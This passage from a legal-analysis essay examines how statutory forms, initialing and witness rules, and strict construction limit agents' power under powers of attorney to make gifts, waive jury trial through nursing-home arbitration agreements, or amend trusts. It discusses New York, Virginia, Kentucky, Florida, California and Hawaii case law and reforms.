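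The witness requirement was probably the rider's most useful feature. The principal had to tell two people who would not receive gifts under the rider that it reflected her wishes and that she had signed it voluntarily, and they confirmed this by signing. Her statement was better evidence of her wishes than initials, but it was still limited. The witnesses did not have to read the rider or ask how much the agent could give away, and she could satisfy them by answering "yes" to a question from her lawyer.

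The commission intended the rider to mark an exceptional decision, and said that a principal who didn't need it could leave it out. The $500 limit worked against that purpose. A grandmother who gives $100 to each of six grandchildren exceeds it. In *New York's Power of Attorney Law is Effective September 1, 2009*, the law firm Cole Schotz told clients that a principal who wanted to authorize larger gifts, "i.e., virtually every case", needed the rider or a non-statutory document. If a law firm prepares the rider for nearly every client, a client may sign it as routinely as the other papers.

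### The amendments of 2010

The legislature had to correct the new law within a year. According to LegiScan's *NY S05910* (2009), the correcting bill became law on August 13, 2010, and directed the commission to study the new rules over two years. The changes took effect in September 2010.

The New York State Senate's *A. 8392--C* suggests what had gone wrong with the original act. The bill removed "major" from the rider's title, an odd word for gifts above $500. It also excluded eleven kinds of document from the statute, including powers given to lenders, shareholders' voting proxies and real estate brokers' listing agreements. The original act defined "power of attorney" so broadly that it could have covered such business documents, although people did not sign them with an elderly person's gifts in mind.

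The bill also provided that mistakes in spelling, punctuation or formatting would not disqualify a form. It otherwise kept the requirements that the form use the exact statutory wording and that the principal sign the rider and the main form together.

### The lawyers' case for repeal

A few years later, the New York State Bar Association began a campaign against the form. In 2015 it set up a task force of practitioners from five of its sections, and its House of Delegates unanimously approved the task force's report in January 2016. The association's *New York Should Revise Current Power of Attorney Form* (2016) quotes the task force's chair, elder law attorney Ellen Makofsky, who called the form "needlessly complex" and had clients whose modified powers of attorney were longer than their wills. The association's *Urges Legislature to Simplify Complicated Power of Attorney Document* (2017)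 asked lawmakers to stop harmless and typographical errors from invalidating a form.

The sponsor's memorandum for the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S3923A* (2019) states the case most fully. It says that the main form and the rider had different signing rules, which led people to routinely execute them improperly. The combined document could have more than twenty places to initial. A defect might not be discovered until the principal had lost capacity and could no longer sign a replacement. Banks lacked the staff to check every word, so many had gone back to accepting only their own forms. The memorandum also reports that an "overwhelming number" of practitioners and their clients had found that the form did not make principals more aware of what they were granting.

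The complaint about errors is credible because lawyers see many signings and can recognize a missing witness or an empty bracket. But the memorandum gives no figure for how many documents failed, or how many failures involved the rider. The one decision it cites, *Beman v. Siena College* (2015), concerned an agent who had signed a legal complaint for the principal. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case because powers of attorney had to contain certain exact wording. A drafting fault could therefore still end a lawsuit five years after the legislature had tried to fix the problem, but the case did not involve a failed gift.

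The lawyers' claim about awareness is weaker. A lawyer cannot easily know whether a client who nods and signs has understood a gift power, and practitioners had other reasons to dislike the form. It took time to prepare and, according to the memorandum, a mistake could have dire consequences for the attorney. Their opinion still deserves some weight, because a document that confuses the principal is unlikely to help her decide. Some legislators still had doubts about the bill. In March 2020, nine members of the Senate Judiciary Committee voted for it, three voted for it with reservations and two voted against it.

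The commission's 2007 argument did not depend on the rider being convenient. If the rider is meant to slow the principal down, some inconvenience is intended. The commission could also have answered that the exact wording rule and the $500 limit caused much of the trouble, and that the legislature could change both while keeping the separate signature. By then, however, the commission was in no position to defend the rider. The New York State Law Revision Commission's *Power of Attorney Study* lists a preliminary report on the rider in 2010 and a final report in 2012, and notes that the commission has been inactive since 2016.

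### The return to a single document

The governor signed the reform on December 15, 2020, and it took effect on June 13, 2021. It abolished the rider for new documents but left existing valid riders in effect. A principal who wants her agent to make substantial gifts, including gifts to the agent, now has to grant that authority expressly in the Modifications section of the main form. Without such a clause, the agent may make routine gifts of up to $5,000 a year in total, ten times the old limit. The form's wording must substantially conform to the statute but doesn't have to match it exactly.

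New York dropped the separate signing for gifts but kept a witness requirement. The enacted version of section 5-1501B requires two witnesses for every power of attorney, and the notary may again be one of them. *The Improved Power to Plan* (2021), an article for estate planners, welcomed this simpler execution as a way to plan "more effectively and efficiently" for clients. But one signing now covers the whole document, so the witnesses' presence no longer draws attention to the gift power in particular.

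The reform also set a deadline for banks and other third parties. According to the copy of the statute in *POA law*, from the state teachers' pension system (NYSTRS), they have ten business days to honor a statutory form, reject it with written reasons, or ask the agent for an affidavit. A court can award damages for an unreasonable refusal.

The legislature's new arrangement brings back a risk that the commission had already identified. Before the rider existed, a lawyer could enlarge the gift power by modifying the main form, and the commission objected that such changes could be "buried amid masses of legal text". A principal who writes her own sentence in the Modifications section has to think about what it should cover, but a lawyer can fill the section with a standard paragraph before she sees the document.

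Neither side had measured the outcome that mattered most to it. A researcher could compare reports of exploitation before and after September 2009, and the number of documents that banks or courts rejected before and after June 2021. But it would be hard to isolate the rider's effect, because the 2009 law also made agents sign an acknowledgment of their duties, and the 2021 law also introduced damages for unreasonable refusal. The evidence supports the lawyers' view that the rider was difficult to execute, but does not establish whether it prevented any abuse.

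### What another set of initials adds

Law offices often put adhesive "initial here" tabs beside each line that needs a mark, and electronic signing software can take the signer from one required field to the next. After a decision like *Torres*, a careful lawyer has good reason to use the tabs. But they also remove most of the information the initials give about what the principal wanted. In the earlier illustration, 95 percent of principals who wanted the gift power initialed the line, compared with 90 percent of those who had never considered it. If a tab raises both figures to nearly 100 percent, the ratio falls to about 1, and the initials provide almost no evidence that the principal wanted the power.

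The tabs can still reflect the client's decision if the lawyer has discussed each power with her and flagged only the ones she chose, but then the evidence of her decision is in the lawyer's notes, as it was with Douglas.

Requiring more initials does not necessarily help. Suppose the form has a second line confirming the gift power, and 98 percent of those who initialed the first line also initial the second, whether or not they have thought about it. The second set of initials then doesn't change the odds that the principal made a real decision. A question that interrupts the routine could be stronger evidence. A witness might ask the principal to explain, without looking at the form, who could receive gifts and how large they could be. If 95 percent of those who wanted the power could answer, but only 50 percent of those who had never considered it, a satisfactory answer would multiply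 the odds by 1.9. Combined with the first set of initials, it would raise the probability of a real decision from 50 percent to about 67 percent. New York did not require witnesses to ask anything so specific.

Each additional requirement also gives people another chance to make a mistake. The next table compares a rule that has one requirement, such as a single set of initials, to a rule that has eight, like New York's procedure for gifts to the agent. If people complete each requirement correctly with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, a document meets all eight with probability *p*⁸. The values of *p* in the table are invented.

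| Chance of completing each requirement correctly | Wanted grants that fail with one requirement | Wanted grants that fail with eight |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 8% |
| 98% | 2% | 15% |
| 95% | 5% | 34% |

A person who makes one mistake is more likely to make others, so somewhat fewer documents would fail than the table suggests. An experienced law office would also make fewer mistakes than a family using a downloaded form. Still, the calculation shows how a form could be "routinely" defective even though each step was easy.

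The loss can be large when a power the principal meant to grant fails. Suppose a mother, after talking it through with her lawyer, wants her daughter to be able to give away the mother's savings if the mother ever needs Medicaid. She initials the rider but misses the SGR line on the main form, and she has dementia by the time her daughter needs the power. The law treats the blank line as a refusal, so the family may have to ask a court for the authority the mother thought she had given. A form could reduce this risk by requiring the principal to mark either "grant" or "withhold" for each power. A blank would then show that she had missed a line while she could still correct it.

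States could also let courts excuse the fault. Some states allow a judge to uphold a badly executed will if there is clear and convincing evidence that the person intended it to be a will, and a similar rule could let a judge uphold the mother's grant based on her lawyer's notes. The rule would be less useful for a power of attorney, because an agent needs a bank to accept the document promptly. A bank employee can check a line for initials but can't take evidence about what the principal wanted.

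## Strict construction of broad wording

Initialing rules work on documents that list powers separately. Many powers of attorney also contain a sentence that lets the agent do everything the principal could do herself, which, read literally, includes giving away her house. Judges usually apply strict construction, reading a grant of authority narrowly so that general or doubtful words do not confer an extraordinary power. This can protect a principal who signed sweeping language without thinking about gifts, but the result often depends on small differences in wording that she probably never considered.

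### Olive Casey's power of attorney

In December 1973, Olive Casey of Virginia signed a durable power of attorney naming her son Robert as agent. It let him lease, sell, convey, transfer or mortgage her property "for such consideration as he may deem advantageous" (consideration is what the other side gives in return). A general clause also authorized every other act "as I myself might or could do if acting personally", but the document did not mention gifts.

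Olive's husband owned about 90 percent of the couple's assets. From 1974 he made yearly gifts to their three sons and to trusts for the grandchildren, in order to reduce estate tax. Olive joined in to release her dower, a wife's legal interest in her husband's land. By 1980 she had Alzheimer's disease and could not manage her affairs. After her husband died in 1982, Robert continued the plan with her own property, giving the family, including himself, about $111,000 in cash and land over two years. She still had more than $426,000 and more income than she needed, and nobody accused Robert of fraud.

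After Olive's death, the Internal Revenue Service argued that Robert had lacked authority to make the gifts, so they were revocable and belonged in her taxable estate. The Tax Court sided with the family because of the broad wording and the pattern of earlier gifts. A federal appeals court reversed in *Estate of Casey v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*. No Virginia court had decided the point, so Judge Phillips (1991) had to predict how the state's highest court would rule.

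Phillips thought it might well adopt a flat rule that a formal, comprehensive durable power of attorney never includes the power to make unrestricted gifts unless it expressly grants that power. South Carolina's highest court had adopted a similar rule for all powers of attorney in 1985. Such a rule removes a temptation for agents, and a drafter who wants to allow gifts needs to add only a few words. Phillips considered it especially suitable for durable powers, because a principal who has lost capacity can no longer stop her agent and depends on how carefully the document was drafted.

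Even without a flat rule, Phillips would have read Olive's document the same way. It named sale, lease and mortgage but left out gifts, which he called a "glaring omission". The words "convey" and "transfer" did not cover gifts, because the same sentence required consideration and the next one let Robert invest the proceeds. Phillips read the general clause as adding only the minor powers needed to carry out the tasks already named. On that reading, Robert could presumably hire a surveyor to help sell a field but could not give the field away.

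The family also argued that Olive would have approved of the gifts. Phillips was willing to assume so, but thought her approval had little bearing on what she intended when she signed. In 1973 her husband was alive and supporting her, and in her own earlier "gifts" she had only released claims on his land.

This part of the reasoning is open to doubt because it assumes that a skilled drafter chose each word and that the principal adopted those choices. Phillips himself described the general clauses as "boiler-plate". If a lawyer copied the whole document from a template, the absence of the word "gift" is no better evidence of Olive's wishes than its presence would have been. Judge Kiser agreed with the result but would have relied on the flat rule alone. He was not prepared to reject as clearly erroneous the Tax Court's finding that Olive intended to allow gifts. A flat rule is easier to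 defend because it does not depend on a theory of what she was thinking. It makes the people who want the gifts responsible for getting the words into the document.

### Virginia's exception for a history of giving

Virginia's legislature responded in less than five months. A statute signed in March 1992 provided that an agent with authority to do any act the principal could do may make gifts in line with the principal's personal history of making "or joining in" lifetime gifts, wording that closely fit Olive's situation.

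The same appeals court applied the statute to older gifts in *Estate of Joseph E. Ridenour v. Commissioner of the Internal Revenue Service* (Chief Judge Ervin, 1994). Less than three weeks before Joseph Ridenour died in 1987, his son had written nine checks for $9,500 each to himself and his family. The court upheld the gifts. Joseph had given relatives stock, real estate and cash over many years, partly to save tax. His power of attorney also differed from Olive's in that it did not require consideration, began with the general grant, and introduced the specific powers with a phrase preserving that grant's generality.

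Virginia adopted the uniform Act in 2010 but kept its own exception for gifts, which is now subsection H of the Code of Virginia's *§ 64.2-1622. Authority that requires specific grant; grant of general authority*. A Virginia agent needs express words to change a beneficiary or amend a trust, but can make gifts under a blanket clause if the principal used to make similar ones. An agent who is not a close relative cannot use the exception for personal benefit.

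To apply the exception, a judge must decide what counts as a history. *Davis v. Davis* (Goodwyn, 2019), a Supreme Court of Virginia case, concerned Dickey Davis, a horse trainer who became quadriplegic in 1993 and gave his mother a power of attorney. In October 2013 he married Rae Mills, who had been caring for him. Later that month he nearly died in hospital, and six days after that his mother transferred property worth more than $2 million to herself and two of her other children. He died in November. His will had left Rae several parcels of land and his bank deposits.

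The trial judge upheld the transfers, relying on the mother's power to "sell and convey" and on three earlier transactions that he counted as gifts. Dickey had once written his brother a check for $10,000. He had also leased land to Rae's son for 90 years for $1,000 and let him use it as collateral for a loan. The Supreme Court reversed. The court read "sell and convey" as describing an ordinary sale, in which a deed follows a contract, so the phrase did not authorize gifts. The lease and the collateral arrangement were not gifts because Dickey got something in return, and a single check did not establish a history of giving. Justice Goodwyn told trial judges to compare the purpose, nature, frequency, amount and recipients of the principal's gifts with those of the agent's.

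Those factors are sensible, and they would distinguish Joseph Ridenour from Dickey Davis fairly easily. Yet a trial judge had approved the transfer of nearly everything Dickey owned based on one check and a lease, and Rae needed an appeal to reverse it, six years after Dickey's death. Under a flat rule, Dickey's history would not have been at issue.

### What an "all acts" clause carries under the uniform Act

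Under section 201(c) of the uniform Act, a blanket clause granting authority to do all acts that a principal could do gives the agent the general authority described in sections 204 through 216. Those sections cover the thirteen everyday subjects on the statutory form but not gifts, which fall under section 217. Section 201(c) is also subject to section 201(a), so the blanket clause does not authorize any of the eight acts listed there.

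The Act gives a general clause more effect than *Casey* did. Phillips treated the clause as little more than an aid to the listed powers, so an agent whose document listed only real estate might have been unable to deal with a pension. Under section 201(c), the same clause covers retirement plans, insurance, litigation and the other general subjects, whether or not the drafter listed them. If two grants overlap, the broader one controls under section 201(e), again subject to the restrictions on the dangerous acts. A principal can therefore use one sentence to let her agent handle all her ordinary business, and a bank does not have to guess what that sentence covers.

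In Olive Casey's case, the Act would produce the same result as Phillips. Robert could have sold her land and invested the money, but he could not have given either away. A court would have no reason to examine her marriage, her earlier gifts, the placement of a phrase or how carefully she had drafted the document.

However, the rule protects the principal only from the eight acts on the list. Signing away the right to sue in court, for example, isn't one of them.

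### Two admissions to one nursing home

On August 16, 2008, Olive Clark and Joe Wellner entered the Winchester Centre, a Kentucky nursing home run by Kindred Nursing Centers. Olive's daughter Janis and Joe's wife Beverly signed the admission papers as their agents. Each also signed an optional agreement to have a private arbitrator, rather than a judge and jury, decide any later dispute with the home. Both residents died the following year, and their families sued over the care the home had provided. Kindred asked the court to send the claims to arbitration.

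Whether it could do so depended on the two powers of attorney. Olive's, signed in 2006, let Janis "transact, handle, and dispose of all matters" affecting Olive or her estate "in any possible way". It then listed specific powers, stated that they did not limit the general one, and ended the list with authority to do everything Olive could do if present. Joe's, signed three months before he entered the home, let Beverly collect and sue for money due to him, and make contracts "in relation to both real and personal property". The last of its ten numbered paragraphs let her act as fully as Joe could, but only in the matters already set out, and barred her from giving away any of his estate.

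Kentucky's Supreme Court decided both cases, along with a third involving another company, in *Extendicare Homes, Inc. v. Whisman* (2015). Justice Venters, writing for the court, first interpreted each document. Joe's power to sue did not cover the agreement because there was no claim to pursue when Beverly signed it. His contract clause did not cover it either. Venters accepted that an injury claim is personal property, but held that the agreement concerned Joe's constitutional right to go to court, which is not property.

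Olive's clause, by contrast, was worded so broadly that it covered the agreement "regardless of Olive's actual intent", though Venters thought there might be "considerable doubt" whether she had consciously intended to give up a jury trial.

This result was hard to predict from the court's earlier decision in *Ping v. Beverly Enterprises* (2012). The principal in that case had authorized "every act and thing whatsoever requisite and necessary to be done" and directed that the document "be liberally construed". The court still limited her daughter's authority to financial and medical matters, partly because of the words "requisite and necessary", and refused to enforce an arbitration agreement the daughter had signed. Few people signing a power of attorney could know that "in any possible way" would give an agent more authority than the wording in *Ping*.

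### What silence could not authorize

Olive's estate had lost the argument over the wording, but the Kentucky court ruled for the estate, four to three, by applying an additional rule, later called the clear-statement rule. Under that rule, an agent could waive the principal's rights of access to the courts and trial by jury only if the power of attorney clearly authorized it.

Venters defended the rule by listing what else the universal clause would permit if judges took it literally. An agent could give up the principal's freedom of worship, bind her to personal servitude, consent to an arranged marriage for her or agree to put her child up for adoption. He argued that nobody would infer such powers from general words. The state constitution calls the right to a jury "sacred". People often sign durable powers long before they deal with a nursing home, and a principal who wanted her agent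 to be able to agree to arbitration could easily add a sentence saying so.

His examples show that a grant of power over "everything" always has some limits, but they are less convincing as a defense of this particular rule. Arranging a marriage is a personal decision that hardly anyone would expect to delegate, while nursing homes routinely offer arbitration agreements and agents routinely sign contracts. Venters had also accepted that an agent with power to conduct a lawsuit may settle it, which gives up a jury trial too.

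Justice Abramson, in dissent, thought an unrestricted power to make contracts plainly included a contract to arbitrate. A principal who disagreed could write an exclusion, as the third resident, Van Buren Adams, had done for gifts and guarantees. Both judges therefore expected the principal to anticipate the problem, but if she signed a stock form without thinking about arbitration, Abramson would treat it as authorized and Venters would not. Venters's default fits better with the idea that an agent's authority should come from the principal's decision, at least for rights that matter to her.

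Abramson also warned that the rule violated federal law, and on that point she was right.

### Kindred v. Clark and the remand

The Federal Arbitration Act requires states to treat arbitration agreements like other contracts. A state court may refuse to enforce one on a ground that applies to any contract, such as fraud, but it may not apply a rule aimed at arbitration. In May 2017 the US Supreme Court struck down Kentucky's rule by a vote of seven to one, according to SCOTUSblog's *Kindred Nursing Centers Limited Partnership v. Clark* (2017). Justice Thomas dissented because he has long held that the Act does not apply in state courts, and Justice Gorsuch took no part.

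Kentucky's rule did not mention arbitration by name. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, held that this made no difference because giving up a jury trial is the defining feature of an arbitration agreement. In *Justices rebuff Kentucky rule invalidating arbitration agreements signed under power of attorney*, Ronald Mann (2017) quotes her description of the rule as "too tailor-made to arbitration agreements". The state court had suggested that it might also demand explicit authority for waivers of other fundamental rights. Kagan found no Kentucky case that had done so, and compared the supposedly general rule to one that applied to arbitration agreements "and black swans". She noted that an agent needed no special wording to settle a claim or agree to a trial without a jury.

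The families had also argued that the federal Act governs only the enforcement of agreements, and that states may decide whether an agreement exists. DiMatteo (2017) explains in *Kindred Nursing Centers, L. P. v. Clark* that the Court rejected this distinction and applied the Act to both questions. Otherwise, states could undermine the Act "trivially" easily, according to the summary of the opinion by Kagan (2017).

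The decision does not affect the uniform Act's list. Congress has passed no comparable statute protecting gifts or changes of beneficiary from special state rules, so legislatures can still require express authorization for them. A legislature that added arbitration agreements to the list would probably face the same objection as Kentucky's court did. The justices also did not hold that judges must read blanket clauses broadly. The Kentucky court had already read Olive's clause that way, so once the clear-statement rule was struck down, it had to enforce the agreement Janis had signed.

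Joe's case went back to Kentucky because the justices could not tell whether the rule had influenced the state court's reading of his document. In November 2017 the Kentucky court, again by four votes to three, said that it had not. Justice Venters (2017), in *Kindred Nursing Centers Limited Partnership v. Wellner*, reasoned that his court could not have been demanding a clear statement when it interpreted Joe's document, because it had been willing to infer authority to arbitrate from Olive's vague clause. He added that Joe's wording would have allowed Beverly to send an existing claim to arbitration. But she had signed the agreement on admission, before any claim arose, and it didn't buy, sell or otherwise affect anything Joe owned.

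Justice Hughes replied in dissent that an arbitration agreement has no purpose unless somebody has, or may have, a claim. Since the court accepted that a claim is property, she argued, the agreement related to property. Hers is the stronger argument on the wording, because a contract about who will decide a claim seems to relate to that claim at least as closely as an insurance policy relates to an undamaged house. Hughes suspected that the majority was still hostile to arbitration, and its thin distinction gives some support to that suspicion. Her reading would have bound both principals.

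| | Olive Clark | Joe Wellner |
|---|---|---|
| Main wording | All matters, "in any possible way" | Numbered powers over money, property, taxes and health care |
| State court's reading of the words, 2015 | Covers the arbitration agreement | Does not cover it |
| Effect of the clear-statement rule, 2015 | Agreement fails | Agreement fails on this ground too |
| Final result, 2017 | Agreement binds her estate | Agreement does not bind his estate |

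The blanket clause therefore bound Olive, while the itemized one did not bind Joe, even though his document contained more evidence of decisions, including a refusal to allow gifts. The court itself doubted that Olive had thought through her clause, yet her estate lost its right to a jury. Her daughter may not have thought much about it either, since she signed the agreement with the admission papers.

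This happens partly because a judge who reads a document strictly looks for the limits of what the principal granted. An act that is not on a list of powers is outside the grant, but a clause covering everything has no limits unless the judge finds them elsewhere. Phillips took them from the list that came before Olive Casey's general clause, and the drafters of the uniform Act put them in a statute. The Kentucky court tried to supply a limit through its own rule, but federal law prevented it. Without such a limit, a drafter can avoid strict construction by being less specific, even though the rule is meant to encourage considered grants.

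### Named powers and transfers under another name

Strict construction does not protect a principal whose form names the power. The widow in the opening example initialed a line for gifts of any size, so a judge has no doubtful wording to read narrowly. *Casey* and section 201(c) may even encourage stock clauses that list all eight acts, since a lawyer who knows that "everything" will not include gifts has good reason to name gifts in the office template.

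One word may be enough to authorize gifts. The Virginia court in *Davis* noted that "convey", standing alone, would include gifts. It also cited a 1997 North Carolina case, *Whitford v. Gaskill*, in which the power to "sell and convey" did not allow an agent to give land away but a power to "transfer" real estate did. A principal is unlikely to notice the difference between those verbs, so the wording is poor evidence that she decided anything about gifts. Judges also do not always read general powers over trusts narrowly, as the New York case *Perosi v. LiGreci* shows.

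An agent may also be able to describe the transfer as something other than a gift. The New York Court of Appeals' *In the Matter of the Estate of Frank I. Maika* (2023) concerned a father who had authorized several of his children to handle his real estate and health care, but not to make gifts. In 2017 a majority of the agents voted to transfer his house to two of the children as payment for more than seven years of care. He kept the right to live there for life. After his death, the petitioner, Cora Alsante, challenged the transfer.

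The court upheld the transfer by four votes to two, without a trial. For the majority, the deciding question was whether the transfer was a gift or compensation. Uncontradicted evidence showed that the two children had repeatedly asked for payment and that their request had been approved. Only one of them had received anything earlier, and that was a nominal sum, because their father had little cash. On those facts, the majority concluded that the house was compensation and that the power over real estate was enough to authorize the transfer.

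This may well have been fair to the two children, who had provided years of care that the family might otherwise have had to pay for. But one of them, Philip, was also one of the agents who voted for the transfer. Judge Troutman, dissenting, pointed out that the law presumes relatives provide care out of love and affection, and that the evidence showed what the agents wanted rather than what the father wanted. She would have sent the case back to examine whether the transfer was in his best interest. The majority replied that the challenger had not properly raised that issue and that it was irrelevant to whether the house was a gift. Its short opinion does not compare the value of the house with that of the care.

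A ban on gifts is much weaker if an agent can use the principal's largest asset to pay a relative for past help. Agents need to be able to pay caregivers, so a test of whether the principal had agreed to pay, or at least whether the price was reasonable, would probably work better than a narrow definition of payment. Virginia's courts do something similar with sales. Phillips cites a 1970 case in which an agent had express authority to sell but sold to a close relative for too little, and the court presumed fraud. That protection comes from the agent's duties, and a stricter reading of the document would not have provided it.

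### Wishes that a narrow reading defeats

The main objection to strict construction is that it sometimes defeats what the principal wanted. Olive Casey's family may have been right that she would have continued the gifts. The narrow reading increased the tax on her estate without protecting her from anyone, since she had died and her son had acted honestly. A person who writes "everything I could do myself" may mean exactly that, and it can seem perverse for a judge to say she should have been more specific.

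Phillips replied that predictability matters to the many people who draft and rely on these documents, and that a family facing a hard result should seek relief elsewhere. A lawyer who knows the rule can add a gift power in one line. But this reply depends on the principal having had a lawyer. Someone who fills in a downloaded form may believe that its broadest sentence covers gifts.

A more persuasive reply is that wrongly allowing a gift can do more harm than wrongly refusing one, because the principal may need the money for her care and a court may be unable to recover it. If it does four times as much harm, to use an invented figure, a judge should infer the power only if there is more than an 80 percent chance that the principal wanted the agent to have it. A long record of similar gifts, like Joseph Ridenour's, might provide that much confidence, but a stock sentence that nearly everyone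 signs cannot. The ratio would be lower for a rich principal making small gifts to save tax than for a widow whose house is most of what she owns.

A family may also be able to get a judge's approval before the agent makes a gift. Under the Code of Virginia's *§ 11-9.5* (2006), an agent with a durable general power could ask a court for authority to make gifts, after giving the principal notice. The judge had to consider the size of her estate, her future needs, her history of giving, her estate plan and the tax effects. Advance approval answers much of the objection for large gifts, because a judge can take account of the principal's wishes while her money is still there. For small gifts, such as a grandchild's birthday check, the application would probably cost more than the gift.

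## Trust amendments that need authority in two documents

Strict construction cannot help a principal whose power of attorney expressly authorizes a dangerous act. Florida, California and Hawaii add a safeguard for one such act, changing a trust, by requiring that the trust document also allow an agent to make the change. Initialing every line of a downloaded power of attorney is therefore not enough to let an agent change the principal's trust.

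In a living trust, one person (the settlor) transfers property to a trustee, who manages it for her while she is alive and distributes it after her death to the people she has named. She is often the first trustee, and if the trust is revocable, she can amend or cancel it while she has capacity. People use revocable trusts mainly as a substitute for a will, according to the official comment to the Uniform Trust Code, NCCUSL's model law on trusts (comment reproduced by the Kansas Judicial Council). The settlor usually also signs a "pourover" will, which moves any property left outside the trust into it at her death.

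An agent who can amend such a trust can therefore redirect an estate without changing the will. Suppose the widow in the opening example had placed her house in trust for her son and daughter equally. If the son could use his power of attorney to remove his sister from the trust, he would receive the whole house, along with the other property that his mother's pourover will left to the trust.

### Where the permission has to appear

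Even if a principal in Florida has initialed the power to amend or revoke her trust, her agent may use it "only if the trust instrument explicitly provides for" such a change "by the settlor's agent", according to the statute published by the Florida Senate. The condition covers any trust created by the principal or on her behalf, so it applies to irrevocable trusts too, but the principal's initials are enough to let an agent create a new trust.

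Section 602(e) of the Uniform Trust Code is weaker because permission in either document is enough. An agent may use the settlor's powers over a revocable trust only where this is "expressly authorized by the terms of the trust or the power". The drafters required express words because they thought most settlors want the trust to be their main arrangement for managing property, with the power of attorney as a backup for assets outside the trust and for tasks such as signing tax returns. That is a good reason to doubt that a settlor wanted her agent to override the trust, but it seems to support requiring permission in the trust itself, which the drafters did not do.

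In states that have enacted both this code and the 2006 Act on powers of attorney, section 201(a) of the Act still requires an express grant in the power of attorney, but that grant is enough if the trust does not mention agents.

In California, an agent can modify or revoke a trust only if both the trust and the power of attorney expressly allow it. Section 15401(c), in FindLaw's *California Code, Probate Code*, requires permission only in the trust, barring an agent from modifying or revoking it "unless it is expressly permitted by the trust instrument". Public.Law's *Probate Code section 4264* adds that the power of attorney must expressly grant the authority, which the agent may then use "only as provided in the trust instrument". Hawaii reached the same result by changing "or" to "and" in the uniform text.

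| Law | Express grant in the power of attorney | Express permission in the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Required, with initials | Required |
| California | Required | Required |
| Hawaii | Required | Required |
| Uniform Trust Code alone | Enough by itself | Enough by itself |
| Uniform Trust Code with the 2006 Act | Required | Not required, but the trust can forbid the change |

### Perosi v. LiGreci

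In November 1991, Nicholas LiGreci of New York created a trust for his three children and made his brother John the trustee. The trust's only asset was a $1 million life insurance policy. The trust was irrevocable, and its terms ruled out "any alteration or amendment".

In April 2010, Nicholas signed New York's statutory power of attorney, naming his daughter Linda Perosi as his agent. He also signed the gifts rider the state then used. A month later, Linda signed an amendment to the trust as his agent. It removed John and the accountant who was next in line, and made her own son trustee. Nicholas died 15 days after that. Linda and her son then asked a court to make John account for the trust and hand over its property, and John asked the court to cancel the amendment.

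A New York statute lets the person who created an irrevocable trust amend it if everyone with a beneficial interest consents in writing. All three children had done so. The dispute was about whether Linda could exercise her father's right to amend the trust for him.

The trial judge, Maltese (2011), ruled in *Perosi v LiGreci* that Linda could not amend the trust, because the right to amend was personal to Nicholas unless the trust provided otherwise. The power of attorney let Linda create trusts and name trustees, but he read this wording as "forward looking", so it did not cover existing trusts. He also noted that John had served for nearly 19 years, apparently without incident, and that the only evidence that Nicholas wanted him removed was the petitioners' own statements.

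Four appeals judges unanimously reversed. Leventhal (2012), in *Matter of Perosi v LiGreci*, agreed that neither the form nor the statute behind it specifically authorized the amendment. But he reasoned that an agent is the principal's "alter ego" and can do anything the principal is not required to do in person. His examples of acts that must be done in person were making a will, swearing to facts from personal knowledge, and marrying or divorcing. No New York statute required trust amendments to be made in person, and the trust did not prohibit Nicholas from acting through an agent. Leventhal thought any presumption against such amendments should come from the legislature.

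This is close to the opposite of an express-authorization rule, because the agent has the power unless something takes it away. Leventhal may not have needed to go so far, since the power of attorney let Linda "designate the trustee, income beneficiary and remainder beneficiary of any trust", which a judge could have read as covering a change of trustee. He quoted the clause but relied on the general principle, so a dispute about who should run a trust became authority for a much broader rule.

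The facts favored Linda. On its face, her amendment gave nobody a larger inheritance, although John argued that she was trying to deprive him of his commissions and increase the children's shares. Nobody alleged that Nicholas lacked capacity either. But if he had capacity, he could have signed the amendment himself, and his signature would have supplied the evidence that Maltese found missing.

An earlier New York case reached the opposite result, even though the evidence of the settlor's wishes was stronger. In December 2000, Robert Goetz was dying, and he and his wife suspected that one of their sons had treated them unfairly in a property deal. They decided to let her choose how the children would share his revocable trust. Robert signed the amendment, but the lawyer did not notarize it. His wife signed it the next day as his agent, and he died three days later. Scarpino (2005), in *Matter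 of Goetz*, held the amendment void because neither the trust nor the power of attorney explicitly authorized her to make it. He warned that if he accepted it, a court might logically have to accept a codicil (a change to a will) signed by an agent.

Leventhal distinguished *Goetz* partly because Robert's trust reserved to him the right to amend it. Oddly, this meant that an agent could amend a trust that barred all amendments but not one that allowed only its creator to amend it. Farrell Fritz's *Lessons to be Learned From the Power of Attorney*, an article for practitioners, attributes both decisions to the lack of a New York statute comparable to section 602.

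### The same papers in Florida

If Nicholas had signed the same papers in Florida after its rule took effect in October 2011, Linda's amendment would have failed because the trust did not explicitly allow an agent to amend it. She would also have needed his initials beside a specific power to amend existing trusts, and Leventhal found no such power in the form. The children's consent would not have supplied either permission.

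Under Florida's rule, John would have remained trustee unless Nicholas validly replaced him or a court removed him, and nobody claimed that he had breached his duties. The rule would have protected Nicholas's 1991 choice of trustee, but it would have defeated the wishes of all three people the trust was meant to benefit, and perhaps those of Nicholas, if he had asked Linda to act. That drawback is modest if Nicholas could still sign his own name, but it would be much greater if he had lost capacity and his brother had become a poor trustee.

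### Later decisions on amendments by agents

Several courts have since refused to find the power to amend a trust in general wording. Lathrop GPM's *Minnesota Court of Appeals Rules Power of Attorney Insufficient* describes a 2023 decision about a daughter who held a statutory form power of attorney and tried to amend her incapacitated mother's trust. The court ruled against her because the trust explicitly reserved amendment to the mother.

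In North Dakota, William and Verna Hansen created a joint trust in 1997 with a separate share for each of them. Each gave up "control or power of any kind or nature" over the other's share. On the same day, William signed a power of attorney that let Verna transact "all and every kind of business" for him. She used it twice to change who would receive trust property after her death. The trial judge thought the general clause was enough. Jensen (2025), in *Matter of William C. Hansen and Verna Hansen Trust*, reversed that ruling 26 years after William's death, because the state's version of section 602(e) requires express authority in either the trust or the power of attorney.

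North Dakota's rule did not require permission in a second document, but the second document still showed that the general clause was weak evidence of William's wishes. He had signed a specific statement that Verna would have no control over his share, even though the stock clause he signed the same day, read literally, would have given her full control of it.

*In the Matter of the Douglas Kui Tung Ho Trust* (Leonard, Wadsworth and Guidry, 2025) concerned Hawaii's stricter rule. Douglas Ho's 2021 trust left the remainder of his property to a foundation that did not exist. According to a declaration in the case, he had meant to set it up but became too ill to sign the papers. In January 2022 his agent amended the trust to name a foundation with a slightly different name, incorporated the same day. The judges held the agent's amendments invalid because neither the trust nor the power of attorney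 expressly authorized them, so the result would have been the same under a rule requiring authorization in only one of the documents. They sent the case back for the trial court to explain which foundation Ho had intended to benefit.

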